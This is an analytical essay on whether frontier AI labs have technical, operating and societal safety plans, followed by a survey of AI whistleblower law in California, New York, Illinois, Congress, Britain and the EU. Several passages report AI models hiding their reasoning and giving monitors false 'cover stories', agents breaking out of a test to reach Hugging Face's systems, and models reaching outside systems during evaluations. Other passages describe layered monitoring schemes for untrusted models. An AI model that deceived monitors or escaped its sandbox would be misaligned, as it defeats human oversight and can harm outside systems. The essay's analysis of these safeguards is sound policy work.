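When companies ask the government to restrain their whole industry, competitors and commentators look for a commercial motive. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that Amodei's fears are convenient because acting on them would crush his competition. This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. Other skeptics call the warnings advertising, or a distraction from present harms such as plagiarism.

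In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) calls all these stories clearly false. He argues that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried, that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be very stupid.

For the first argument, he cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 10% or higher. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, though he overstates the independence of Hinton, who worked at Google until 2023. For the second, he cites a 62-page record of a 2013 discussion in which Amodei debated the risk of superintelligence, years before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. In a 2017 podcast, Amodei worried that companies would race and neglect safety, and hoped they could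 cooperate.

This evidence refutes the idea that the companies invented the danger to sell chatbots. It is weaker against the charge of regulatory capture, because people can sincerely fear something and still favor the remedy that benefits them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes an objection that doesn't depend on bad faith. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and argues that such a company should not set the pace.

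One test for regulatory capture is whom a rule would burden. A $20 million compliance program would be trivial for a company with $60 billion in revenue and ruinous for one with $40 million, so requiring it of everyone would protect the largest companies. A cap on the most capable models would restrain the leaders and give others time to catch up. An equal limit on every company's speed of improvement could keep them all in their current order, which would suit whoever is ahead. The proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI contain elements of all three, but the details that would determine whom they burden don't exist yet.

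The companies' lobbying would be better evidence of their motives than their essays. Curi and colleagues reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, wrote that tech companies have long announced one position while paying lobbyists and trade associations to pursue the opposite. Fortune noted that Anthropic and OpenAI must disclose their risks to investors before they go public. Those disclosures carry legal consequences that a blog post doesn't, but lawyers tend to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus because a company that has warned its investors is harder to sue.

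## Checking the claim: what plans the labs have

The labs have published research agendas and safety rules, current staff have commented on both, and outside experts have graded them. This evidence supports Dex Hunter-Torricke's complaint about the economy better than it supports a general charge that the labs have no plan.

### DeepMind's plan for AGI

Of the three labs, Google DeepMind has published the document that most resembles a technical plan. It has 30 authors, including Shane Legg and Alex Turner, who later left after his campaign for limits on military work failed. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, had in mind AI that performs at the level of the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They thought AI this powerful could plausibly exist by 2030, and sorted the ways it might do severe harm into four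 areas:

- Misuse: a person uses the AI to do harm that its developer doesn't want, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.
- Misalignment: the AI knowingly does something harmful that its developer didn't intend, such as giving a wrong answer that it knows will survive human checking.
- Mistakes: the AI does harm without realizing it. An agent running a power grid might burn out a line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance.
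- Structural risks: harm comes from the way many people, organizations and AI systems interact, with no single one at fault.

The plan covers misuse and misalignment. The authors expect ordinary safety engineering to prevent most severe mistakes, and they leave out structural risks because these often require new norms or institutions.

DeepMind plans to guard against misuse by first testing whether a model has a dangerous ability. If it does, the company would train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor its users, limit access to vetted customers and protect the model's files from theft. A separate team would then try to get past these safeguards. Because a real attacker might make more effort, the team would get advantages such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work.

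The first defense against misalignment is better training. Trainers have to judge a model's work, which gets hard once the model knows more than they do, so one proposal is to use AI to help. For example, trainers could reward two copies of a model for finding flaws in each other's answers. If one copy hid an error in a bridge design, the other would be rewarded for pointing it out to a human judge who might have missed it.

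The second defense assumes that the training has failed. DeepMind would treat the model like an employee it doesn't trust, restricting its access and monitoring what it does. Monitors that use little compute would check every action and pass suspicious cases to more capable monitors. If a model took a million actions a day, the first monitor might flag 10,000, a more capable one might narrow those to 50, and people would read the 50.

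Shah and colleagues call this "a roadmap rather than a solution". They concede that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could not yet catch a model that was only pretending to be aligned. In 2025 a developer could argue that its models were too weak to do severe harm even if they tried, but the authors warned that this argument might soon stop working. Once OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, it could no longer make that argument about cyberattacks.

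The authors also set aside "novel risks from superintelligence" as future work. They think they can plan a few steps ahead because AI's abilities should not jump suddenly while computing power and research effort grow gradually. That assumption limits the size of each step but not the time between steps. If AI did most of the research, a lab might take twelve steps in a year instead of one, leaving its safety staff a month to deal with each. The authors foresee this and expect that AI would then have to do more of the safety work too.

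### Whether DeepMind has a roadmap for superintelligence

Rohin Shah, the paper's first author, later debated this gap with a critic in the comments under one of his posts. The critic asked whether he had a plan for misaligned superintelligence. Shah replied that it made no sense to "have a plan" in the way AI safety writers use the phrase. His approach, which he said was not necessarily DeepMind's, was to forecast abilities and risks some way ahead, work out how to address them, and repeat. He thought the paper's defenses against misalignment could scale to superintelligence, but he expected problems he had not foreseen.

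The critic expected any large and important project to have a roadmap. Shah answered that this matched his experience with research projects of up to about ten person-years, but not with large and complex ones. The critic then offered ten-to-one odds that projects such as Apollo and the Manhattan Project had high-level roadmaps early on, meaning a set of core technical problems with plausible solutions to try. Shah replied that the paper contained a roadmap by that standard.

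Part of the dispute was therefore about the meaning of "plan". The rest was about whether a lab can correct its mistakes as it goes. At some point, a lab's methods will have to work on a model that could seize control, after being tested only on models that couldn't. Shah accepts this, but he thinks the step between those models is much smaller than the distance from Gemini 3 to superintelligence, so researchers could learn a great deal before taking it.

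His approach is reasonable for a lab that can wait whenever the next step looks unsafe. Competition makes waiting harder, and his paper acknowledges that one developer's restraint may accomplish little if a careless one races ahead. The paper also isn't a full technical plan, because it sets no deadlines for particular research to succeed.

The critic also asked Shah to say loudly, inside DeepMind and in public, that the lab had no roadmap for misaligned superintelligence. Evan Hubinger has admitted roughly the same about his own lab, Anthropic.

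### How one researcher's post became an admission by Anthropic

On 10 September 2026, the Argentine news site iProfesional reported that Anthropic admitted it still didn't know how to control the risks of superintelligence (*Anthropic admite que todavía no sabe cómo controlar los riesgos*, 2026). In another version of the headline, the company admitted that it had no plan.

The claim probably comes from Hubinger's reply to Jacob Coxon less than two days earlier. The Next Web had already shortened that reply to say that Anthropic had no plan yet, which an editor could easily turn into a company admission. But Hubinger was giving his own view, and only about aligning superintelligence. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reported that he thought the risk from current models was low and was worried about superintelligence that arises when AI helps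 build its own successors. The headlines left out that qualification.

Some of Anthropic's leaders had known about Hubinger's concerns for almost a year. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), which he posted under the name evhub, adapts a document he had written for colleagues that autumn. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, and Jan Leike were among those he thanked for discussions and comments. Hubinger considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. He thought it would be a close call whether to trust the considered values of one Claude model or those of a median human.

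### What OpenAI and Anthropic have instead

Unlike DeepMind's paper, Anthropic's public safety roadmap has dated goals, but they are not binding, and meeting them would not solve the problem Hubinger describes. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, tries to infer the rest of the strategy from the company's conduct, and argues that Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. In CA23's account, the company would then pause, use up its lead over rivals doing alignment research, and go on to build superintelligence in the hope of a "pivotal act", a drastic step that would end the danger from other AI projects.

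CA23 calls this plan one of the very few fully laid-out plans for lasting safety, but considers it deeply flawed, partly because Anthropic would probably have less than a month's lead. If the alignment research needed a year and Anthropic was three weeks ahead, Anthropic would have to persuade its rivals to wait or go on with 49 weeks of work undone. The plan is a critic's reconstruction, so it can't count as a published plan, but it identifies a number that a real plan would need, the length of Anthropic's lead.

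Opinions of Anthropic's technical work also depend on how hard alignment turns out to be. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the company could succeed if safety mainly requires excellent operations and people who care. He writes that if the problems go well beyond that, "things look rather grim for everyone".

OpenAI broke up the team that was supposed to build an automated alignment researcher by 2027 but still aims to automate AI research in general. DeepMind researchers treat automation as a way to speed up alignment research, not as its main goal.

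OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that one of the company's main safety tools, chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring, is getting weaker. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) quotes a September 2026 essay in which he wrote that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". Because Pachocki still works at OpenAI and published the essay on its website, this is stronger evidence of a gap in the company's technical plan than a similar remark from someone who had resigned.

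### Planning for the day after a catastrophe

All three labs have published safety frameworks, so the claim that they have no operating plan is wrong. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework visibly affected how the company handled Astra. Much less is public about what the labs would do in an emergency.

Axios reported in October 2026 that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through how the public and politicians might revolt after an AI catastrophe. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that the executives expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack, that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

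An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company's teams work through a range of scenarios in preparedness exercises and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

Curi reports that the planners focus mainly on educating members of Congress, though they also test worst cases. The executives think regulation can't pass now, and they want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. They assume that Democrats would quickly try to shut AI down but would struggle, partly because the economy now depends on building AI infrastructure.

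That is mostly preparation for the political aftermath. A plan for the emergency itself would name who can shut down a data center at night, who calls the power companies, and which customers lose access first. OpenAI may rehearse these steps in its exercises, but its spokesperson didn't describe any of them.

No lab could handle every emergency alone, because anyone can download and run open-weight models. Curi describes a recent campaign against financial organizations in South Korea in which a hacker allegedly used tools built on Chinese models to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers. The security firm CrowdStrike found that the hacker had asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell the data. Even if Anthropic had closed that account, the theft could still have happened.

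A better example of an operating plan appeared on the same day as the Axios story. After more cases of its models reaching real outside systems during tests, Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. Herbst quotes the company's promise to keep the ban until it confirms that its security and monitoring "reliably catch behaviors like these". The ban has a clear trigger and a condition for lifting it, although Anthropic itself decides when that condition is met.

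### Unreleased models that worry staff

In November a second Axios story, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. The article is based on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' debates. They said researchers have no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models, some of which hide their reasoning or give monitors a false "cover story". Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

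With that many sources, this is clearly more than one unhappy employee's opinion. But the sources are anonymous, some work outside the companies, and "many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of it. Some employees also told Axios they feared executives would choose profits over safety, which is a prediction about a decision the executives had not yet made.

A lab can also decide not to release a model for ordinary reasons. Anthropic's August risk report described an unreleased "Model 2" that staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company said it trains many exploratory versions it never intends to release. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic also said following the report's safeguards would make a pause on its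 most capable models unnecessary. The employees who spoke in November may have been thinking of newer models.

One proposal is for the companies to keep their strongest models in-house and sell only products that draw on them. This would keep the models away from criminals, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which unreleased models carried out. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may slow down or hold back even when that is costly, citing an earlier delay to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

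Both replies describe operating plans. Neither company told Axios how it would bring the models under control, which was the sources' main complaint.

### Jobs and the distribution of wealth

The labs have published more analysis of AI's economic effects than promises to address them. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei tried to begin a "battle plan" against the risks of powerful AI. Anthropic's seven co-founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. That is a real commitment to distributing wealth, but it binds them only as individuals, and they will choose where the money goes.

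Anthropic had already published *Preparing for AI's economic impact* in October 2025, a list of policy ideas ranging from training grants to taxes on AI use and national funds that would own stakes in AI companies. The company offered the ideas for discussion and did not adopt them as its own positions. Most would require legislation.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises to use any influence it gains over AGI to ensure that everyone benefits. The charter doesn't specify an amount, a date or a way to tell whether OpenAI has kept the promise.

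The two companies also disagree about how serious the problem is. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) covered their public dispute in May and concluded that nobody knows how it will turn out. Software engineering openings on the job site Indeed had risen more than 18% in a year, while openings overall had fallen 4.3%.

This uncertainty is a reason for labs to make conditional promises about jobs, as they do about dangerous abilities. A lab could agree to pay 2% of its revenue into a fund for displaced workers if unemployment in the most exposed occupations passed 10%. With $60 billion in revenue, it would owe $1.2 billion a year if that happened and nothing if it didn't. None of the documents described here contains such a rule.

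DeepMind's 2025 paper doesn't provide a plan for mass unemployment, which it would class as a structural risk. It leaves structural risks to others. Hunter-Torricke's claim therefore holds up if it means that no lab has committed to a societal plan, though it would be wrong to conclude that nobody at the labs has thought about one.

### The AI Safety Index

Outside experts have graded some of these plans. For the latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a company survey. Seven reviewers then graded each company from A to F in six areas, guided by 37 indicators.

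In the Future of Life Institute's summary, Anthropic came first overall with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. For safety frameworks, which roughly match operating plans, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+ and DeepMind a C. Grades were much lower for existential safety, which roughly matches technical plans and includes strategies for keeping control of highly advanced AI. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a D+ in that area, DeepMind received a D, and the other six companies failed. Reviewers called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate" and objected that finding a misaligned model is not the same as preventing one.

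The recommendations are more useful than the letters because readers can check them. The institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It could not tell whether any body inside DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. It also found that the leading companies had weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

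There is good reason to treat the grades with caution. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for AI regulation and launched a multimillion-dollar national campaign for it in February 2026. Some reviewers are also campaigners, including Sneha Revanur, who runs the advocacy group Encode. Another reviewer, Stuart Russell, said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so", but their written policies don't go that far.

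The method also hides disagreement. Reviewers choose their own weights, and the institute publishes only the averages. If four reviewers gave a company a C, worth 2 points, and three gave it an F, worth 0, the average would be 1.14, or about a D. Seven reviewers who all gave it a D would produce nearly the same average.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before OpenAI slowed Astra's release or either company let in embedded evaluators. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* cautions that the grades assess companies' practices and don't certify any model as safe or unsafe.

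Nobody knows how to control superintelligence, so no lab could earn an A for it, and a D+ is weak evidence of negligence. But Hubinger and Pachocki have described similar gaps from inside two of the graded companies, so the low marks can't be due only to the reviewers' politics.

### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

The index relies mostly on what companies choose to disclose, but evaluators embedded in a lab can see more. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access like that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

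Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners report to a regulator that can punish the bank. METR can only publish what it finds. Publishing is still valuable because METR could tell the public if, for example, Anthropic cut a three-week test to four days, as long as METR's staff noticed and the redactions didn't remove that finding.

OpenAI described its arrangement a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The scope matters as much as the right to publish, because an assessor studying how well OpenAI monitors its agents might never learn how many people still test for biological threats.

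Neither arrangement covers Google DeepMind. In the table below, "partial" means a lab has published some of what such a plan would need. DeepMind's operating plan is marked "partial" because it is unclear who can halt a deployment.

| Lab | Technical plan | Operating plan | Societal plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partial | Published | Partial |
| Anthropic | Partial | Published | Partial |
| Google DeepMind | Published for AGI, partial for superintelligence | Partial | Not found |

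## Whistleblower law applied to these cases

An employee who finds that a lab is breaking its own safety rules may want to tell someone, and the lab may want to fire the employee for it. Whistleblower law forbids this only in some cases. Most such laws apply four tests:

- Who is speaking? Some laws cover all employees and others only certain ones. A few extend to contractors and people who have left.
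- To whom? A manager or a government agency usually counts. A newspaper or a social media site usually doesn't.
- About what? The report normally has to concern a broken law, though some laws add serious dangers that are still legal.
- With what belief or evidence? The speaker usually needs reasonable grounds but doesn't have to be right.

Suppose a tester sees no record of a biology test that the lab had promised to run, and reports this to the state attorney general. The law would forbid retaliation even if another team had run the test under a different name, because the tester's belief was reasonable. But it usually would not protect a tester who told a reporter instead, even if the test had never been run.

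A disclosure that fails a whistleblower law's test for protection can still be legal, but the speaker has to rely on other laws, the terms of a contract or the employer's restraint.

### California's SB 53

California's law matters most because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered there. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

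SB 53's main protections are for a "covered employee", defined as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a harmful theft of a model's weights, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, points out that this definition could cover everyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team. A court may have to decide how broadly it applies.

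A covered employee can report a violation of the act, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

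That leaves out a lot. If a model contributed to 20 deaths in each of five unrelated incidents, none would be large enough to count, even though 100 people had died. LawAI notes that a cyberattack directed by a person doesn't count either, whatever its scale.

The employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. The act doesn't explicitly protect an employee who tells the public, even when the danger is imminent.

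California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who don't meet the definition if they report a violation of the law to a government agency or to the right person inside the company. It would protect an engineer outside the safety team who reported that a lab had broken SB 53, but not one who reported that the lab was doing something dangerous but legal.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The company must update the employee every month and report to its officers and directors every quarter, excluding any whom the complaint accuses. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also describes this process. Anonymity may not last, because if only eight people knew about a failed test, a manager can narrow the source to those eight. Employees need only good faith to use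 the channel, but if the company identifies them and retaliates, they have a claim under the act only if they had reasonable cause for their report.

An employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court to stop it while the case goes on, and any order the court grants stays in force during an appeal. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation. LawAI thinks this will not deter companies of this size, though an employee's lawsuit might.

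Critics say late amendments weakened the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that the amendments made fewer people eligible for protection and reduced whistleblower safeguards. A California Assembly analysis confirms that legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some kinds of safety incident to those that actually cause harm. Excluding contractors matters because labs often hire outsiders to test models and attack their safeguards. But "illusion" is too strong, because the act also added violations that employees can report.

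### How a broken promise becomes a reportable violation

The Right to Warn signatories objected that whistleblower law focuses on illegal activity. SB 53 partly addresses this objection by making some of a company's own promises enforceable. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and if it doesn't, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

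A lab might promise in its framework that outside experts will spend at least ten days attacking a model's safeguards before release, then release the model after six. Before SB 53, that would have been a broken promise and perhaps an embarrassing news story. Now an employee can take the test schedule to the attorney general without having to prove that the model endangers anyone.

The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. LawAI notes that employees who report such statements to the authorities have protection for the first time.

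SB 53's weakness is that the company writes the rule it must follow. This gives its lawyers a reason to prefer wording like "appropriate testing", which is nearly impossible to violate, over "at least ten days", which is easy to violate. A company can also withdraw a promise without anyone's permission, though it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. An employee who thought Anthropic was wrong to drop its pledge to pause would not have had a violation to report on that ground alone.

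An employee's case also depends on which document contains the promise. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their legal duties in documents separate from their better-known voluntary policies. An employee might think OpenAI broke its rule to "halt further development" when it kept working on Astra. If that rule appears only in the Preparedness Framework and not in the document OpenAI publishes to comply with the law, the employee would have to argue instead that OpenAI had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. OpenAI could reply that its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time, which the act accepts as a defense.

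SB 53 applies even less to Google's old promise not to build AI for weapons. The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines to exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", so Alex Turner's objections to the Pentagon contract probably would not have qualified for protection.

A protected report may also result in no action. The attorney general can sue over a violation, but LawAI sees no clear mandate to intervene when a danger doesn't involve breaking the law. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but from January 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymized summary of them each year. Unlike resignation posts, these summaries could give outsiders an official indication of what safety staff are reporting.

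### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025), the bill originally contained protections against retaliation. None of the ten section headings in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which replaced the earlier text, concerns whistleblowers. The codified *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) has the same ten sections.

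The omission matters less than it would in California, because New York's general whistleblower law already covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger is to one person. The RAISE Act also prohibits large developers from violating their own frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An employee in New York could therefore report a breach of the RAISE Act under the general law.

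Illinois copied California more closely. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses nearly the same definition of a covered employee and the same threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. It adds the state's emergency management agency to the permitted recipients and requires the same kind of anonymous internal channel.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the whistleblower duties begin on 1 January 2027, a year before the duty to have a framework and have it audited. During 2027, an employee in Illinois could report a catastrophic danger but not a breach of a framework that the state did not yet require.

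The Illinois whistleblower section also lacks California's rules on legal fees, court orders and the burden of proof. The act creates no private right to sue, so an employee would probably have to use the state's general Whistleblower Act. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the same bill amended the Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation for reporting violations in good faith. The act also seems to contain a drafting error, because it exempts employee reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests, but the whistleblower provisions are in Section 20. Until legislators correct this, a cautious employee might worry about who could read a report.

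### The federal bill

Republican Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Congress in May 2025. The bill would protect current staff, former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure "to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

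The federal bill sets no minimum number of deaths. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) illustrates the difference with the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test and reached Hugging Face's systems. Suppose an employee had noticed the weakness in the test environment beforehand and told a government agency. To be protected under SB 53, the employee would have needed reasonable cause to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Under the federal bill, a known hole in a particular test would likely count as a specific danger.

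Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that the words "appropriately respond" could let an employer point to any response, however superficial, and argue that the report falls outside the law. For example, if OpenAI had scheduled a repair for the following month, it might have called that an appropriate response. The danger is somewhat smaller than they suggest, because the bill also protects employees who reasonably believe that the response was inadequate.

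An employee may report to regulators, law enforcement, the attorney general, members and committees of Congress, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. Someone who suffers retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. An employee who won would get reinstatement, double back pay and damages. No contract could waive these rights or force the person into private arbitration first.

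The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a page on the bill-tracking site PolicySoup. In June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons had offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own version. All of these were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August, so employees could not yet rely on them.

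Wider negotiations could also weaken employees' existing protections. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a draft from Senate negotiators would override state AI laws. If Congress removed California's requirement to follow a published framework without creating a federal one, the employee with the test schedule would no longer have a violation to report. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

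Even the campaigners put other demands ahead of whistleblower protections. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations asked for binding safety standards, independent audits and respect for state laws. They said whistleblower protections deserved attention but left them out of their minimum demands. Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner signed the letter.

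If OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares, the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act will also apply. It protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders. If a company then told investors that it followed its safety framework when it did not, an employee who knew this might have a securities complaint as well as a safety complaint.

### Four speakers and two laws

The table applies SB 53 and the federal bill to four people. All four work or worked for a lab in California, and the fourth has left.

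| Speaker | SB 53 | Federal bill, if passed |
|---|---|---|
| A communications head publishes an essay about jobs and inequality | Not protected: fails on speaker, recipient and subject | Not protected: fails on recipient and subject |
| A researcher posts on X that AI could kill everyone | Not protected: fails on recipient, and perhaps on speaker and subject | Not protected: fails on recipient, and perhaps on subject |
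| A safety evaluator tells California's attorney general that the lab breached its legally required framework | Protected, with reasonable cause | Uncertain: may fail on subject |
| A former employee tells a reporter that the lab hid a failed test | Not protected: fails on recipient, and perhaps on speaker | Not protected: fails on recipient |

The communications head resembles Dex Hunter-Torricke. Neither law treats mass unemployment as a safety danger, so he would gain nothing by sending the same essay to the attorney general.

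The researcher resembles Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining and might not count as a covered employee. Coxon had resigned, so Anthropic could no longer fire him, but Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks still worked there when they publicly agreed with him. Neither law would have protected them if Anthropic had disciplined them for those posts, although there is no sign that it tried.

Hubinger would have passed the recipient test if he had said the same thing to his manager, but the subject test would still have been hard to pass. A chance above 10% that AI kills everyone is substantial, but a forecast about the next decade doesn't identify a specific danger in what the company is doing now. A report that the company had skipped a required test on a particular model would identify one.

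The evaluator is the only one of the four whom SB 53 clearly protects. Protection under the federal bill is less certain because, as Gitau and colleagues point out, the bill covers violations of federal law, and breaching a framework violates state law. The evaluator would have to show that the breach also involved a failure to respond to a serious danger. A late document wouldn't count, but releasing a model with a broken biology filter might. It is also unclear whether a state attorney general is a permitted recipient, although the office could count as a law enforcement agency.

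Protection also depends on who employs the evaluator. Someone from an outside organization such as METR could do the same work as a lab employee, see the same breach and have no protection under either text against retaliation by the lab. Anthropic couldn't fire METR's staff, but it could end their access or pressure METR to remove them.

If the former employee went to a regulator instead of a reporter, the federal bill would apply, and a non-disclosure agreement could not take that protection away. It is less clear whether SB 53 would apply, because its definition refers to employees but not former employees. Someone fired for an earlier report could presumably still sue, but someone who first reported after leaving might not qualify.

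### Britain and the European Union

British law can protect some disclosures to the press, so it is more useful to the fourth speaker. It also limits the lifetime ban on criticism that some DeepMind staff in London found in their contracts. The Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer to the extent that it would stop the worker from making a protected disclosure.

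The rule doesn't remove the rest of the clause. It applies only when a worker discloses information and reasonably believes that doing so is in the public interest and that the information tends to show a listed wrong. These wrongs include crimes, breaches of legal obligations, dangers to anyone's health or safety, and attempts to conceal any of these. Sofia Liguori's remark that she was ashamed to work at Google was an opinion, so the rule would not stop Google from enforcing the clause against it. The rule could protect a worker who disclosed evidence that a contract was helping someone break the laws of war.

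The legal obligation can come from another country's law. A London evaluator who learns that Google has breached the framework that California law requires may therefore have something to report, even though Britain has no similar statute.

The law sets stricter conditions for going to a newspaper. The worker must reasonably believe the information is substantially true, not be acting for personal gain, and be acting reasonably in the circumstances. Usually the worker must also have raised the matter with the employer or an official regulator first, or have good reason to fear punishment or a cover-up. The conditions are looser for exceptionally serious wrongs. A DeepMind tester whose managers had ignored a written report of a hidden test failure might meet the conditions.

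A forecast of catastrophe might also go unprotected, because British law covers a danger that exists or is "likely". In *Kraus v Penna*, a 2003 appeal about breaches of legal obligations, the judge took "likely" to mean more probable than not. If a tribunal applied the same reading to dangers to safety, a researcher who put the chance of disaster at 10% would not meet the test.

From August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the 2019 EU whistleblower directive to reports of violations of the Act. The directive covers former staff, contractors, and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. Covering relatives would matter in the AI industry because, as LawAI notes, both members of a couple often work in AI in the San Francisco area. The directive also protects people who go public after the authorities fail to act in time, or when they reasonably believe the public faces imminent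 danger.

The EU's AI Office runs its own reporting channel, which two of the people who wrote the Gitau and colleagues analysis helped develop. The EU rules would help an OpenAI or Anthropic employee in Dublin much more than one in San Francisco, because national courts in the EU must enforce them against the employer. DeepMind's London staff must rely on British law.

### The OpenAI dismissal of January 2026

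Even someone who passes all four tests may struggle to show that they were punished for reporting. Sayidali and colleagues, citing the Wall Street Journal, write that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The product was "adult mode", according to the newspaper's headline.

OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised and that the reason was sexual discrimination against a male employee. She flatly denies this. Sayidali and colleagues present the case as part of a pattern in which AI companies silence insiders, but acknowledge that almost nobody could prove retaliation. The public facts don't establish which account is right.

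When an employee objects often, being fired soon after an objection is weak evidence of retaliation. A safety executive who objects to one launch a month will have objected to something in the few weeks before she is fired, whatever the reason for the firing. The same timing would be stronger evidence for an engineer who had complained once in five years.

Better evidence would include the date of the man's complaint, whether the people who fired her knew about her objections, and how OpenAI had treated others accused of similar conduct. The company has records of most of this, but it also has good reasons not to publish a personnel complaint. A former employee might get the records through a lawsuit, which takes money and time.

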